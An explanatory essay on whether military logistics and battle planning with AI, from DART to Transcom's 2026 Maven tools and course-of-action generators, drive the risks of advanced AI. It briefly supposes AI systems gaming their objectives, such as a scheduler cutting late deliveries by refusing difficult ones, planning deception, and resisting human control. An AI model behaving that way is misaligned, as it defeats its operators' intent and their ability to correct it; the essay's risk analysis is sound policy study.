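# Will military planning and logistics drive the risks of advanced AI?

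## What the question asks

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan operations and to work out how to get people, equipment and supplies to them. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the whole American military, used AI for this work in 2026 during the war with Iran. The United States began its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28. Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and struck American bases in the region with drones and missiles. According to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Transcom sent aircraft through other ports and airfields and spread its fuel over more storage sites.

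To reroute an aircraft, a planner has to know which governments will let it land or cross their airspace. Transcom received that information in hundreds of pages of State Department cables. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes how the command moved its data scientists from a separate building to the operations floor and told them to turn each problem they heard into a usable prototype within 24 hours. One prototype picked out and summarized the cables about basing, overflight or threats to supply lines. Another summarized a day's aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander, including late arrivals, in about 15 seconds. Four or five people had previously spent hours on that task. Both prototypes ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges military data and that staffs also use to find targets.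 Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, provided all of these figures and counted roughly 33 such tools in the first two weeks. The Vanguard USA, in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, looked for a second source for the count and found none.

The question is whether military planning and logistics will drive the risks of advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including long projects, and the systems now approaching that level. Software that summarizes cables is probably not a danger to the world, but *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports a concern that AI might lead to global catastrophe "circuitously" even in roles such as logistics. The paper defines such a catastrophe as a million deaths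 or more, across several regions, within anything from minutes to several years. Answering the question means determining whether such an indirect path exists for advanced AI.

### The terms

Logistics planning means deciding what people, equipment and supplies move where, when and by which transport. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025), an airlift planner has to keep track of details such as diplomatic clearances, the condition of the airfields, whether anyone at the destination can move the pallets, and whom to call when the plan changes.

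Battle planning means choosing objectives and arranging the forces, timing, and artillery, missile and air strikes needed to reach them against an opponent. It overlaps with logistics. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), General Randall Reed, who heads Transcom, said that his command sometimes has to have everything in place before another command can begin, and that AI lets him hand over movement options earlier so that the other commander can develop his own plan sooner. Because a battle plan is unusable if it can't be supplied, whoever or whatever draws up the transport options narrows the choice of battles.

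A course of action is a complete candidate plan that a staff presents to a commander for comparison with others. The US Army's research laboratory has an experimental platform, COA-GPT, that generates and compares these plans. The laboratory took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the aim is to reduce planning time from hours or days to seconds.

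COA-GPT and the Transcom tools are both decision support systems, which gather information, make or rank options, and leave the formal decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) acknowledges that the literature has no single clean definition and lists six functions instead. The software takes in all kinds of data, generates information for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people, and connects directly to existing systems. For a logistics planner, it might report which units are about to run short of ammunition and how to resupply them. Automation goes beyond this kind of advice, because the software can also write an order in the right format and send it to the unit that will execute it. The word "support" is therefore slightly misleading, since once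 a person has decided, much of the work people used to do to carry out the decision can happen without them.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. The Vanguard USA mentions an earlier interview in which Samuelson said Transcom used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. An agent doing this might look up a runway, find that there is too little fuel there and move on to the next airfield without a new request. The cable tool, by comparison, mostly reads and reports.

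Alignment, a term from AI safety research, is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. One difficulty is communicating that intent clearly to machines, which Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT, calls a major scientific hurdle. Another, which Maas and colleagues point out, is that machine-learning systems often reach the goal they were set in ways that nobody intended, some of them hazardous. For instance, a scheduling system instructed to reduce late deliveries could succeed by refusing the difficult ones.

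Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or withdraw an AI system that acts against their interests. Bad alignment alone does not amount to this. If an AI scheduler starts refusing deliveries and a sergeant switches it off, the command has not lost control. A harder case is a headquarters that could switch the system off in the middle of a war but has forgotten how to work without it. Whether that counts as loss of control is partly a matter of definition, but the practical result may be much the same.

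### Three meanings of "drive"

When people say that military use drives the risks of AI, they may mean that it does harm directly, as when a planning system errs or an enemy deceives it, and people die. DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) covers a speech in which Reed himself warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". (A model hallucinates when it produces false statements in the same confident form as true ones.) Such harm does not require advanced AI, because even a mediocre model can cause it if people rely on it.

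They may also mean that military demand changes what developers build. The harm could then appear far from any battlefield, for example in a civilian product with an ability that developers first perfected for a defence contract, or in a model that lost a safeguard because a military customer objected to it. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which advises donors, includes military competition over AI and its implications for long-term AI safety among the strategic risks that deserve more money.

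Or they may mean that deployment lets a system do things it otherwise couldn't. A model that can write an essay on a student's laptop may, with the same abilities, read secret reports in a transport headquarters, send orders that units are used to obeying, and perhaps one day direct vehicles.

It is useful to separate these claims because they call for different evidence and different remedies. Accident records and experiments are relevant to direct harm. Finding out whether demand changes AI requires looking at budgets, contracts and what developers did after signing them. The claim about means depends on which system can send what to which machine, and who can cut the link. For example, better training for staff officers would reduce direct harm but would not affect what a laboratory chooses to build.

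### Three harms

The most immediate harms are escalation and error in war. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to nuclear use. A Harvard study group warned in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions risks unintended engagements and leaves less room for diplomacy as a crisis worsens. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the American nuclear forces, told DefenseScoop that his command will keep a human in the loop for decisions. That is reassuring about the decision to fire, but opponents also watch tankers, transport aircraft and fuel stocks for signs of an attack, and a merely efficient movement plan could look to them like preparation for one.

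Another harm is the seizure of power by a few people, who use AI to take or keep control of a state against its laws. The connection with logistics is less obvious, but it exists in principle. Armies have always needed many people's cooperation to move, and any of those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision support to make planning faster and to require less manpower. They count this as a benefit, which it is for a lawful commander, but it also means a plotter would have fewer people to persuade. Alignment does not protect against this, since a system that does exactly what its user intends would also serve a plotter.

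Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's interests and they cannot stop it, does not require anyone to plan it. Maas and colleagues focus on nearer-term dangers, but they say the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses humans in many or all domains) could be especially significant in a military setting. They also note that debates about such systems have mostly imagined them emerging outside defence. Researchers disagree about whether military use makes loss of control more likely.

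These harms can make one another worse. A government can use a war as an excuse to remove checks, and may then be slow to restore them. Protecting against one harm can also make another more likely. For example, a system that obeys its commander instantly and without question is easier to keep under control, but also more useful for staging a coup.

### The argument

Put as strongly as seems fair, the case that military planning and logistics will drive the risks of advanced AI rests on five premises.

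1. Militaries adopt advanced AI early for planning and logistics.
2. These uses reward hazardous abilities and thin out human checking.
3. Military demand is strong enough to change the models or their safeguards.
4. Military value lies in physical effects, so armed forces connect planning systems to machines.
5. The result is more dangerous than civilian development alone would be.

The first premise holds only if adoption is early. DVIDS's *732 AMS leverages artificial intelligence to enhance Arctic TTX* describes how an American air mobility squadron in Alaska used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to adapt a logistics exercise to Arctic conditions. The scenario was a 179-day surge with up to 70 aircraft movements a day, and it included broken forklifts. The squadron certainly adopted AI, but it used a model that Google had already built for everyone, which makes it look more like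 a follower than a pioneer.

Premise 2 contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about AI's abilities. Reed wants AI that can vary supply routes so that an enemy cannot predict them, and that is autonomous enough to ease the load on people who are under ambush with failing communications. A convoy under fire has good reason to want this, but software that makes its plans hard to predict and keeps operating when nobody can reach it would be dangerous if its aims turned out to be wrong. The second claim is about people's ability to check what AI does. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that American staff at an exercise in Morocco took three minutes over a decision that, an officer said, might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the strike, but it is unclear how much that person could have checked in that time.

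The third premise is about bargaining power, and it isn't clear in advance whether AI companies or their military customers have more of it. The Harvard group notes that governments increasingly rely on private companies for the infrastructure and expertise of military AI, so national security comes to depend partly on those companies' business decisions. This suggests that the companies can refuse military requests. The group also notes that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use of their models, so they may not want to refuse. Neither observation settles whether a military customer can change a model that millions of civilians also use.

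Premise 4 requires a link between planner and machine. At the Moroccan exercise, a robot with a machine gun on its roof drove across the desert while a headquarters hundreds of miles away used planning software. The two formed one system only if the software sent orders to the robot. The automated orders that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe go to military units, which include people. If a machine received the orders instead, no person would remain between decision and effect unless someone deliberately kept one there.

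Every version of the argument depends on premise 5, but their other requirements differ. Direct harm requires only that militaries use these systems and that people check them too little. The claim about demand depends on premise 3 and the part of premise 2 about abilities, and it could be true even if no planner ever controlled a vehicle. The claim about means depends mostly on premise 4. A critic could therefore refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

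### Compared with what?

"More dangerous" compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Let *R* be the probability of some harm, such as loss of control, in the actual world, and *R*₀ its probability in a world that is the same except that armed forces do not use advanced AI for planning and logistics. Premise 5 is that *R* is greater than *R*₀. Evidence that *R* is high does not establish this, because *R*₀ may be high too. If, for illustration, *R* were 10 per cent and *R*₀ were 9 per cent, military use would account for one percentage point of the risk, not all ten.

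This matters because civilian customers want many of the same things. Shipping lines also need to route cargo around a closed strait, and airlines need to know which airspace is open. If commercial demand would have produced the same agents at about the same time, military demand would have added very little, even if premises 1 to 4 are all true. *R*₀ could even be the larger number. Maas and colleagues mention that armed forces may expect more robustness than ordinary consumer products offer, and their insistence on reliability might make everyone's systems safer.

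The risks of military use also have to be compared with those of a world without it. The useful comparison is a world in which, from now on, civilian AI development continues but armed forces don't use AI for planning and logistics. A world in which armies had never been involved with AI would not work, because many early advances in computing came out of military projects, as Maas and colleagues recall, and AI without that history would hardly be recognizable. A government deciding whether to abstain alone faces a different comparison, because its rivals may carry on regardless. It could then lose an advantage without making the world much safer.

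The baseline also depends on the harm. For error in war, it is a human staff with older tools. Such staffs make terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. For loss of control, the baseline is a world in which companies still give AI agents access to their networks, their money and some of their machines. For a seizure of power, it includes whatever AI the police, the intelligence services and private firms would have had anyway.

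## Planning military logistics with AI

A logistics plan is a schedule that has to stay within limits, such as how much an aircraft can lift, how much cargo a port can unload in a day, and when each load has to arrive. Computer scientists call these limits constraints, and they call the quantity the planner wants to minimize or maximize, such as days taken or tonnes delivered, the objective. A plan that breaks no constraint is feasible, and the software looks for the feasible plan that does best on the objective. Anything the planner cares about but leaves out of both the constraints and the objective does not affect the result.

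### An airlift with two airfields

Suppose a command has to fly 2,400 tonnes of supplies into a country (all the numbers here are invented). Its ten aircraft each carry 40 tonnes and make two trips a day, so together they can move 10 × 40 × 2 = 800 tonnes a day and could deliver everything in 3 days. But the airfield at the other end can unload only 500 tonnes a day, so the job takes 2,400 ÷ 500 = 4.8 days. More aircraft would not help, because they would have to wait to unload.

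A second airfield can take another 200 tonnes a day. It is twice as far away, so an aircraft manages only one trip a day to it. Let *a* be the number of aircraft on the short route and *b* the number on the long one, with each aircraft keeping to its route. The planner wants to maximize the daily delivery,

min(80*a*, 500) + min(40*b*, 200), where *a* + *b* = 10.

The best split is six aircraft on the short route and four on the long one, which deliver 480 + 160 = 640 tonnes a day. A seventh aircraft on the short route would add only 20 tonnes a day before the airfield reached its limit, compared with 40 on the long route. The job takes 3.75 days, about 25 hours less than it would without the second airfield.

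This example can be solved by hand because there are only two numbers to choose. If the 60 planeloads were all different and each could go to either airfield, there would be 2⁶⁰ ways to divide them, more than a billion billion, even before considering timing. Search under constraints makes such problems manageable. The program makes one decision at a time, usually starting with the highest-priority loads, and works out which options each decision eliminates. Once the loads for the first airfield on Monday reach 500 tonnes, it can discard every plan that adds another, without examining any of them. If a load then can't arrive before its deadline, the program goes back and changes an earlier decision. Finding the best plan can still take too long, so many schedulers start from a passable plan and improve it by swapping loads or moving flights until time runs out.

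If fog then closes the second airfield, someone has to replan. A flight manager might divert an aircraft to the first airfield, where it would take an unloading slot from another mission's ammunition delivery. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling*, from the research institute SRI, describes how the US Air Force's flight managers each looked after individual missions. They had too much data to watch and tended to fix the immediate problem, often at the expense of other missions. SRI's tool monitors weather, airports and aircraft, identifies situations that need action, and works out how each change would affect the whole schedule.

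Suppose a return trip burns 30 tonnes of fuel on the short route and 60 on the long route. The home base holds 2,300 tonnes, and the commander wants to keep 400 of them for evacuating the wounded. The fastest plan makes 45 short trips and 15 long ones, which burn 45 × 30 + 15 × 60 = 2,250 tonnes. The plan is feasible, but it leaves only 50 tonnes. If nobody entered the reserve as a constraint, the software has worked correctly, because it was instructed only to find the fastest plan.

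| Plan | Days | Fuel burned (tonnes) | Fuel left (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First airfield only | 4.8 | 1,800 | 500 |
| Both airfields, fastest | 3.75 | 2,250 | 50 |
| Both airfields, reserve protected | 4.56 | 1,890 | 410 |

Protecting the fuel reserve allows only three long trips and takes about 19 hours longer than the fastest plan. A commander whose troops are running out of ammunition may well decide that saving 19 hours matters more than keeping the fuel, but the unprotected plan uses the reserve without anyone having made that choice. Adding one line to the program fixes this case, but a real deployment has many quantities that need protecting, and some are known only to experienced sergeants. A better search algorithm doesn't help with this and may make it worse, because a less capable planner might have left the reserve alone by accident.

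### DART

Transcom faced this kind of problem after Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. According to *Desert Shield/Storm*, an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the Pentagon called the response the largest rapid deployment of American forces and supplies in history. Planners did not always have a schedule to start from. Major Harry Hamilton found in a study for the Command and General Staff College that the Army's VII Corps deployed without a contingency plan.

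DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had recently started a programme on planning software, with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) as its testbed. Because of the emergency, DART became a tool that staffs could use. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, report that contractors worked intensively through the autumn of 1990 on needs that Transcom had identified, and that Transcom and the US European Command used the product that winter.

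Every large American operation plan came with a database that listed what had to move, from where to where, and by when. On the older systems, creating or changing this database often took longer than the crisis it was for. DART copied the database to a workstation, where a planner could see the movements on a map and edit them. The planner then entered the available aircraft and ships and the capacities of the ports, and ran a simulation of the whole deployment. Graphs compared each port's workload with what it could handle. In the example above, a graph would have shown 800 tonnes a day heading for an airfield that could unload 500. The planner could then change something and run the simulation again, so a person still did much of the search. Berliner and colleagues say that this cycle had often taken days and now took minutes.

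Berliner and colleagues acknowledge that little of this was new, since existing systems already performed all the main functions in some fashion. Planners had lacked modern workstations, databases and graphics, which companies and universities were using while Pentagon procurement lagged behind. The Pentagon had funded a great deal of AI research from early on, but it was late to adopt the products. Berliner and colleagues also noticed that with faster tools, the main limit on analysis was the planner's own skill, and that once people could look at the data easily, they might find that it needed to be more accurate.

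### Did DART pay for itself?

DART owes much of its fame to the claim that it repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (August 1994) says that DART "reportedly more than offset" 30 years of DARPA's AI funding. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cited that assessment but dropped the "reportedly" and said that DART had paid back 30 years of AI research funding from the whole US government. Other accounts credit the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, and say the payback took only a few months.

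Neither the Commerce Department nor Tate gives a figure for the savings, but DARPA's spending suggests how large they would have had to be for the claim to be true. The Commerce Department estimated that the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, or roughly $750 million over the six years. If DARPA supplied only half of that, it spent $375 million, not counting the other 24 years. Savings in staff time could not have covered this, since a hundred planners at $100,000 each, a generous salary for 1991, would cost $10 million a year. The savings would have had to come from ships and aircraft that Transcom no longer needed to charter, or from cargo that it no longer needed to send.

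In a deployment of this size, DART could have saved enough to pay for American AI research, but showing that would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost with the old tools. Iraq invaded in August and DART was in use only in the winter, so Transcom moved the first months' troops and cargo without it. DART was probably very useful and fairly cheap, but this evidence doesn't show that it paid for the research.

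The same assessment reports that AALPS, a program that arranges cargo so that an aircraft stays balanced, cut the time needed to draw up or change a loading plan from about a week to about an hour. This more modest claim is easier to believe because anyone with an old loading plan could check it by timing the work.

### From DART to Cougaar

DART was the first demonstrator in a larger planning programme. According to Tate, DARPA and its Air Force partner committed about $66 million to the programme between 1989 and 1998. Another product was the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution (JADE), which the contractor BBN built to speed up planning in a crisis. JADE drew on a library of old plans. A planner could drag a package of units from a past operation onto a new place on the map, and the software would check the result against its rules and flag what needed changing. It could also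 build parts of a plan from the mission's goals. JADE was still a prototype in 1999, and engineers later built it into the military's Global Command and Control System. Reusing plans saves a great deal of work, but it also carries over their assumptions. If the earlier operation set aside no fuel for evacuations, the new plan will have the same gap unless one of the software's rules detects it.

DARPA began the Advanced Logistics Program in 1996 and spent about $80 million on it. The program divided the planning among many pieces of software, which its engineers called agents. One agent could handle a unit's fuel and another its transport. The agents passed tasks to one another and revised their plans when something changed. They followed rules that programmers had written, so they had little in common with today's AI agents except the name. DARPA released the technology in 2000 as open-source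 software called Cougaar, short for Cognitive Agent Architecture.

The agency then spent about $70 million more on making Cougaar able to survive wartime conditions. Its agents could move from one computer to another and recover their earlier state after a crash. Such persistence would be alarming in a capable system with bad aims, but in a supply network of that period it meant that an ammunition order was not lost in a power cut. A company formed in 2001 sold versions of Cougaar to businesses as well as defence contractors, and by 2006 a large retail chain was using one. Military logistics had shaped a civilian technology, which is consistent with the argument about demand, but nobody seems to have been worse off.

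### What the tools of 2026 have shown

Unlike DART, Transcom's wartime tools read prose as well as tables. They also run on the Maven Smart System. Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reports that Transcom had only recently started to use the platform, and that General Reed was among those who had pushed for it.

Most of the evidence for these tools is about time saved. Samuelson's best figure is for the commander's daily summary. If the four or five people who used to compile it needed three hours each, the tool saves 12 to 15 hours of work a day, or about two full-time jobs. This is useful, but it does not show that cargo arrived sooner or that the summary included any late flight that mattered. To find out, Transcom would have to check a sample of summaries against the underlying records and compare late deliveries with and without the tools. It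 does not appear to have published either comparison. Vincent reports that some of the prototypes are still in use, which suggests that staff found them helpful.

Air University's *Epic Fury*, a set of lessons from the Air Force's college, gives a less flattering picture of supply in the same war. It summarizes a paper by a student, Rodrigues, who describes supply-chain bottlenecks and argues for a formal logistics command system inside the centres that run air operations, so that missions do not fail because of improvised coordination. Rodrigues was not assessing Transcom's apps, which may well have helped, but a command can have excellent summaries of its supply system even when that system is struggling.

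The Pentagon is widening what Maven covers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, named logistics, supply chains, readiness (whether units have the people and equipment to fight) and budgets among the new uses, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). He added that the war with Iran had shown the need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports Stanley's rough estimate that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite a figure of 20,000 active users in 2025 and say that every combatant command had licences by early 2026. These numbers are good evidence that the platform has spread, but they don't show whether it has improved the movement of supplies.

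Munitions are a good example of why commanders want such tools and why the tools are hard to build. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if AI lets artillery find targets faster, the guns will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. The U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive* describes how logisticians at the XVIII Airborne Corps, which pioneered the faster targeting, had to keep contacting subordinate units and add up the remaining ammunition by hand. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Army is now testing tools that track ammunition and fuel and predict when units will need more.

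Such a prediction takes only simple arithmetic. A battery that has 600 shells and fires 150 a day will run out in four days, so if resupply takes three days, it must order more by tomorrow. But if the count of 600 is already two days old, the battery has only 300 shells left and the order is a day late. The age of the count matters far more here than how clever the model is. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reach much the same conclusion in their study of ammunition resupply, which proposes a tool that does not yet exist. They found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is kept in individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides.

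### How much harm can a schedule do?

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls these systems a neglected source of military AI risk. It focuses on highly capable general-purpose models that process information faster than analysts can, with increasing autonomy, and so shorten the time for decisions. This concern applies more obviously to targeting than to transport. Logistics seems safer than other military uses of AI because tasks like booking cargo space don't directly kill anyone, so an argument that AI logistics is dangerous needs separate reasons.

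A schedule commits physical supplies. Once the fuel in the example has gone, correcting the software won't bring it back in time for the wounded. A person normally approves the schedule, but someone who sees that all 2,400 tonnes will arrive on time has little reason to ask about the tanks at home. Driverless vehicles could eventually remove some of the people who would notice the problem along the way.

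Movements also reveal intentions, so a platform that holds data on all of them is a good target for spies. Armies can also use movements to mislead. After Midnight Hammer, the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Transcom officials told DefenseScoop that the operation had underlined the value of deceptive logistics, in which some movements are meant to distract from the real ones. The command had also set up a cell in 2024 to identify potential targets, reasoning that people who understand logistics also understand an adversary's logistics. Nobody said that AI had planned the deception. But a commander who wants misleading movements and has a capable planning system will eventually ask it for some. That goes beyond clerical work, because the system will have to work out what another person believes and how to make that belief false.

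The more successful the system is, the harder it becomes to withdraw. Samuelson told Vincent that there is not much else on the market that does what Maven does, and if Stanley's estimate is even roughly right, several of the older alternatives are gone. A command that can replan in minutes may also decide that it needs fewer spare aircraft and smaller stocks, because it can always reroute. These cuts make sense as long as the software works. But if the command discovers a serious fault during a war, it has to choose between software it doesn't trust and manual methods without the spare aircraft and stocks that made them tolerable. This problem can arise even if the software doesn't resist human control, but such dependence could also make it harder to regain control of a system that did.

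A strong objection is that these tools are narrow and that businesses have used similar ones for decades. In 1994 the Commerce Department was already listing AI programs that assigned airport gates, planned railway traffic and matched barges to towboats. Breaking Defense (2024) describes ARTIV, a military airlift planner that gathers the data for a plan in five to ten minutes and contains no generative AI. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF AI Accelerator’s Fundamental Research Provides Breakthrough for Aircrew Readiness* describes an optimizer that assigns crews to missions based on their training, flying hours and leave, roughly as an airline's rostering software does. Such a program can make bad assignments, but it cannot do anything else. People can read its objective, and its worst plans are mistakes that a human staff could also make. Software of this kind probably adds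 almost no risk to the world, and it may greatly benefit people waiting for food or evacuation.

The reply works less well for the newer tools, because a general model that reads diplomatic cables has no short list of variables and no written objective that an officer can inspect. It also works less well when the two kinds of tool are used together. If the cable reader wrongly reports that the government which owns the second airfield has agreed to let military aircraft land, the narrow scheduler will treat this as fact and produce a plan with no other errors, with six aircraft on the short route and four on the long one. A mistake like this would make some of a parcel company's deliveries late, but here it would send four military aircraft into another country's airspace without permission during a war, and the air defence crew there would have to work out why they had come.

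## Planning battles with AI

Planning a battle involves the same search under constraints as planning an airlift, except that the enemy is planning too, with forces the planner can't fully see, and will react to whatever the planner does. The fog that closed the second airfield was bad luck, but an enemy could have waited until the aircraft were in the air and then bombed the first one.

### A convoy and an ambush

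Suppose an officer has to send fuel by one of two roads, and the enemy has one ambush party, which can cover only one road. The table gives the tonnes that arrive in each case (the numbers are invented).

| | Ambush on the north road | Ambush on the south road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 40 | 100 |
| Convoy goes south | 80 | 20 |

If the last ten ambushes were all on the south road, a program trained on them will send the convoy north and predict that 100 tonnes will arrive. This works until the enemy notices the new route and moves the ambush party there. The program's data were accurate when collected, but its choice of route has made them out of date, and only 40 tonnes arrive.

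In game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, the solution is to choose the road at random. Let *p* be the probability that the convoy goes north. On average, 80 − 40*p* tonnes arrive if the ambush is on the north road, and 20 + 80*p* if it is on the south road. These averages are equal when *p* is one half, so an officer who tosses a coin delivers 60 tonnes on average wherever the ambush party waits. Always going north guarantees only 40. General Reed's wish for supply routes that an enemy cannot predict therefore makes sense.

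The officer can do better than 60 tonnes by deceiving the enemy. If a few empty trucks draw the ambush to the south road, all 100 tonnes get through. The enemy can also use deception, for instance by letting a drone film a fake ambush. Unlike an airlift scheduler, a battle planner can hardly manage without skill at deception, which gives some support to the claim that military planning rewards hazardous abilities.

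Goals also change during the fight. If the troops who needed the fuel have retreated by noon, the figures in the table no longer apply, and the trucks might be more useful for carrying the wounded. In a real battle, nobody can write the table down because neither side knows all of the other's options.

### From an order to a plan

Military staffs divide battle planning into steps. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could carry out each one. Park is a lieutenant colonel in South Korea's defence ministry, and the design draws on US Army manuals. The paper reports no trial of the proposed system.

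Mission analysis comes first. A language model reads the operation order, a text in a standard format that covers the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supplies, and command and signals. The model then lists the tasks that higher headquarters assigned and any it left unstated. An order to seize a hill, for example, implies securing the road to it. Park and colleagues want more precision at this step than at any other, because a misread mission leads to flawed plans.

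Other models estimate where the enemy's units are. They start from the enemy's doctrine, the rules by which its army normally fights. If that doctrine puts command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills, the software fits this pattern to the actual terrain. It then adds the units that drones and scouts have seen, and a generative model estimates where the rest are. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines. Good intelligence officers work in much the same way. The method does worst against an enemy that deliberately departs from its doctrine.

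Next the software generates candidate plans. In the paper's example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. Ridges run across its path, two enemy companies and a platoon hold the front, and part of another company waits behind them. The program combines routes, units and timings, and keeps the feasible combinations. Software can plausibly offer a wider range of plans than a tired staff would. The paper goes further and claims that current AI, given good data, can generate all the possible courses of action. This is hard to believe, since even the airlift with two airfields had too many possible plans to list, and its aircraft were not under fire.

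A simulation then plays each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. Many existing simulations reduce a large unit to a single number for its fighting power and apply fixed rules. Park and colleagues would replace them with models trained on doctrine, historical combat data and plans that officers have judged good. The simulation estimates each plan's chance of success and likely losses, and how reliable these estimates are. The software then recommends a plan.

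Suppose there are three plans for taking the hill. The battalion can attack straight up the road, cross the ridges on one flank, or wait a day for more artillery ammunition. The enemy will probably hold its forward positions but might counter-attack. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Plan | Chance of success if the enemy holds (70% likely) | If it counter-attacks (30% likely) | Overall chance | Worst case |
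|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack up the road | 85% | 20% | 65.5% | 20% |
| Cross the ridges | 70% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| Wait for ammunition | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The attack up the road is best against the enemy's most likely plan. Crossing the ridges is slightly better when both enemy plans are weighted by likelihood (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 = 67). A commander who can't risk losing the battalion would wait for the ammunition, provided the logisticians can deliver it. Someone has to choose which of these criteria to use, even though the software can fill in every column.

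A small change in one estimate would also reverse the recommendation. If the enemy is 75 per cent likely to hold instead of 70, the attack up the road has a better overall chance of success than the ridge plan. The two plans are equal at about 73 per cent, and no intelligence officer can estimate an enemy's intentions that finely. An enemy who wants the battalion on the road may need only a few more dummy positions at the front to make holding look that likely.

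Park and colleagues suggest using the same model to generate the enemy's plans, provided its training includes enemy doctrine. This saves work, but if the model overlooks an option for one side, it may well overlook it for the other. The researchers leave the final decision with human commanders and want the system to explain its recommendations, although they expect that a later, more complete version may exceed human capabilities.

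### Three earlier attempts

Around 1980 the Pentagon wanted war games that could run without teams of human players. RAND, a research organization, set up its Strategy Assessment Center to build them. Programs made up of written rules played the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries, while another program calculated the results of the fighting. Analysts could make the Soviet leadership more cautious or more aggressive and run the war again. They could also read the rules and change any they disagreed with. War colleges and Pentagon offices used the resulting system. Its successor survived mainly as a simulation of military campaigns, and the automated national leaders, the most original part, largely fell out of use.

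CADET, which the US Army sponsored in the late 1990s, had a narrower job. It expanded a commander's sketch of a course of action into a timetable that assigned units to tasks and estimated losses, fuel and ammunition. It also predicted the enemy's reactions and planned responses to them. In 2002, Alexander Kott and the other engineers who built CADET reported a trial in which officers graded plans for five scenarios without being told which ones a staff had written. The engineers found no significant difference in quality, and CADET had taken minutes where the staffs had taken hours. The trial was small and CADET's designers ran it, but the blind grading kept the judges from favouring the machine. CADET remained a research tool and headquarters went on planning largely by hand, so its speed was evidently not enough to get it adopted.

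Deep Green, a DARPA programme from about 2008, took its name from the chess computer Deep Blue. The commander would sketch several options, and the software would combine them with the enemy's options to simulate a branching set of futures. Another component was meant to use reports from the battle to estimate which branch the fighting was following and warn the commander to prepare for what lay ahead. DARPA ended the programme after a few years, and no army is known to have fielded the whole system. Battles are harder to plan than chess games because commanders can't see all the enemy's forces and the rules can change during the fighting.

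In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe how decision support has since moved from hand-written rules to training on data. Developers no longer need to write a rule for every situation, but this leaves analysts without the written rules that RAND's analysts could read and dispute. Wood, Robbins and colleagues also point out that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another, so the current systems need separate descriptions.

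### The systems of 2026

Thunderforge is the project most like Deep Green. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose the company Scale AI to lead it in 2025. Its first intended users are the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale's own site, Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They want AI agents to run thousands of simulations overnight, test the assumptions behind each plan and revise it as the battlefield changes. They write that the agents "will be designed" to do this, which suggests that the work was still at an early stage in January 2026.

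Tadross and Jonker also want to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force's work on battle management software, explained the difference in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A person in the loop helps create the decision. When a person is on the loop, the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions.

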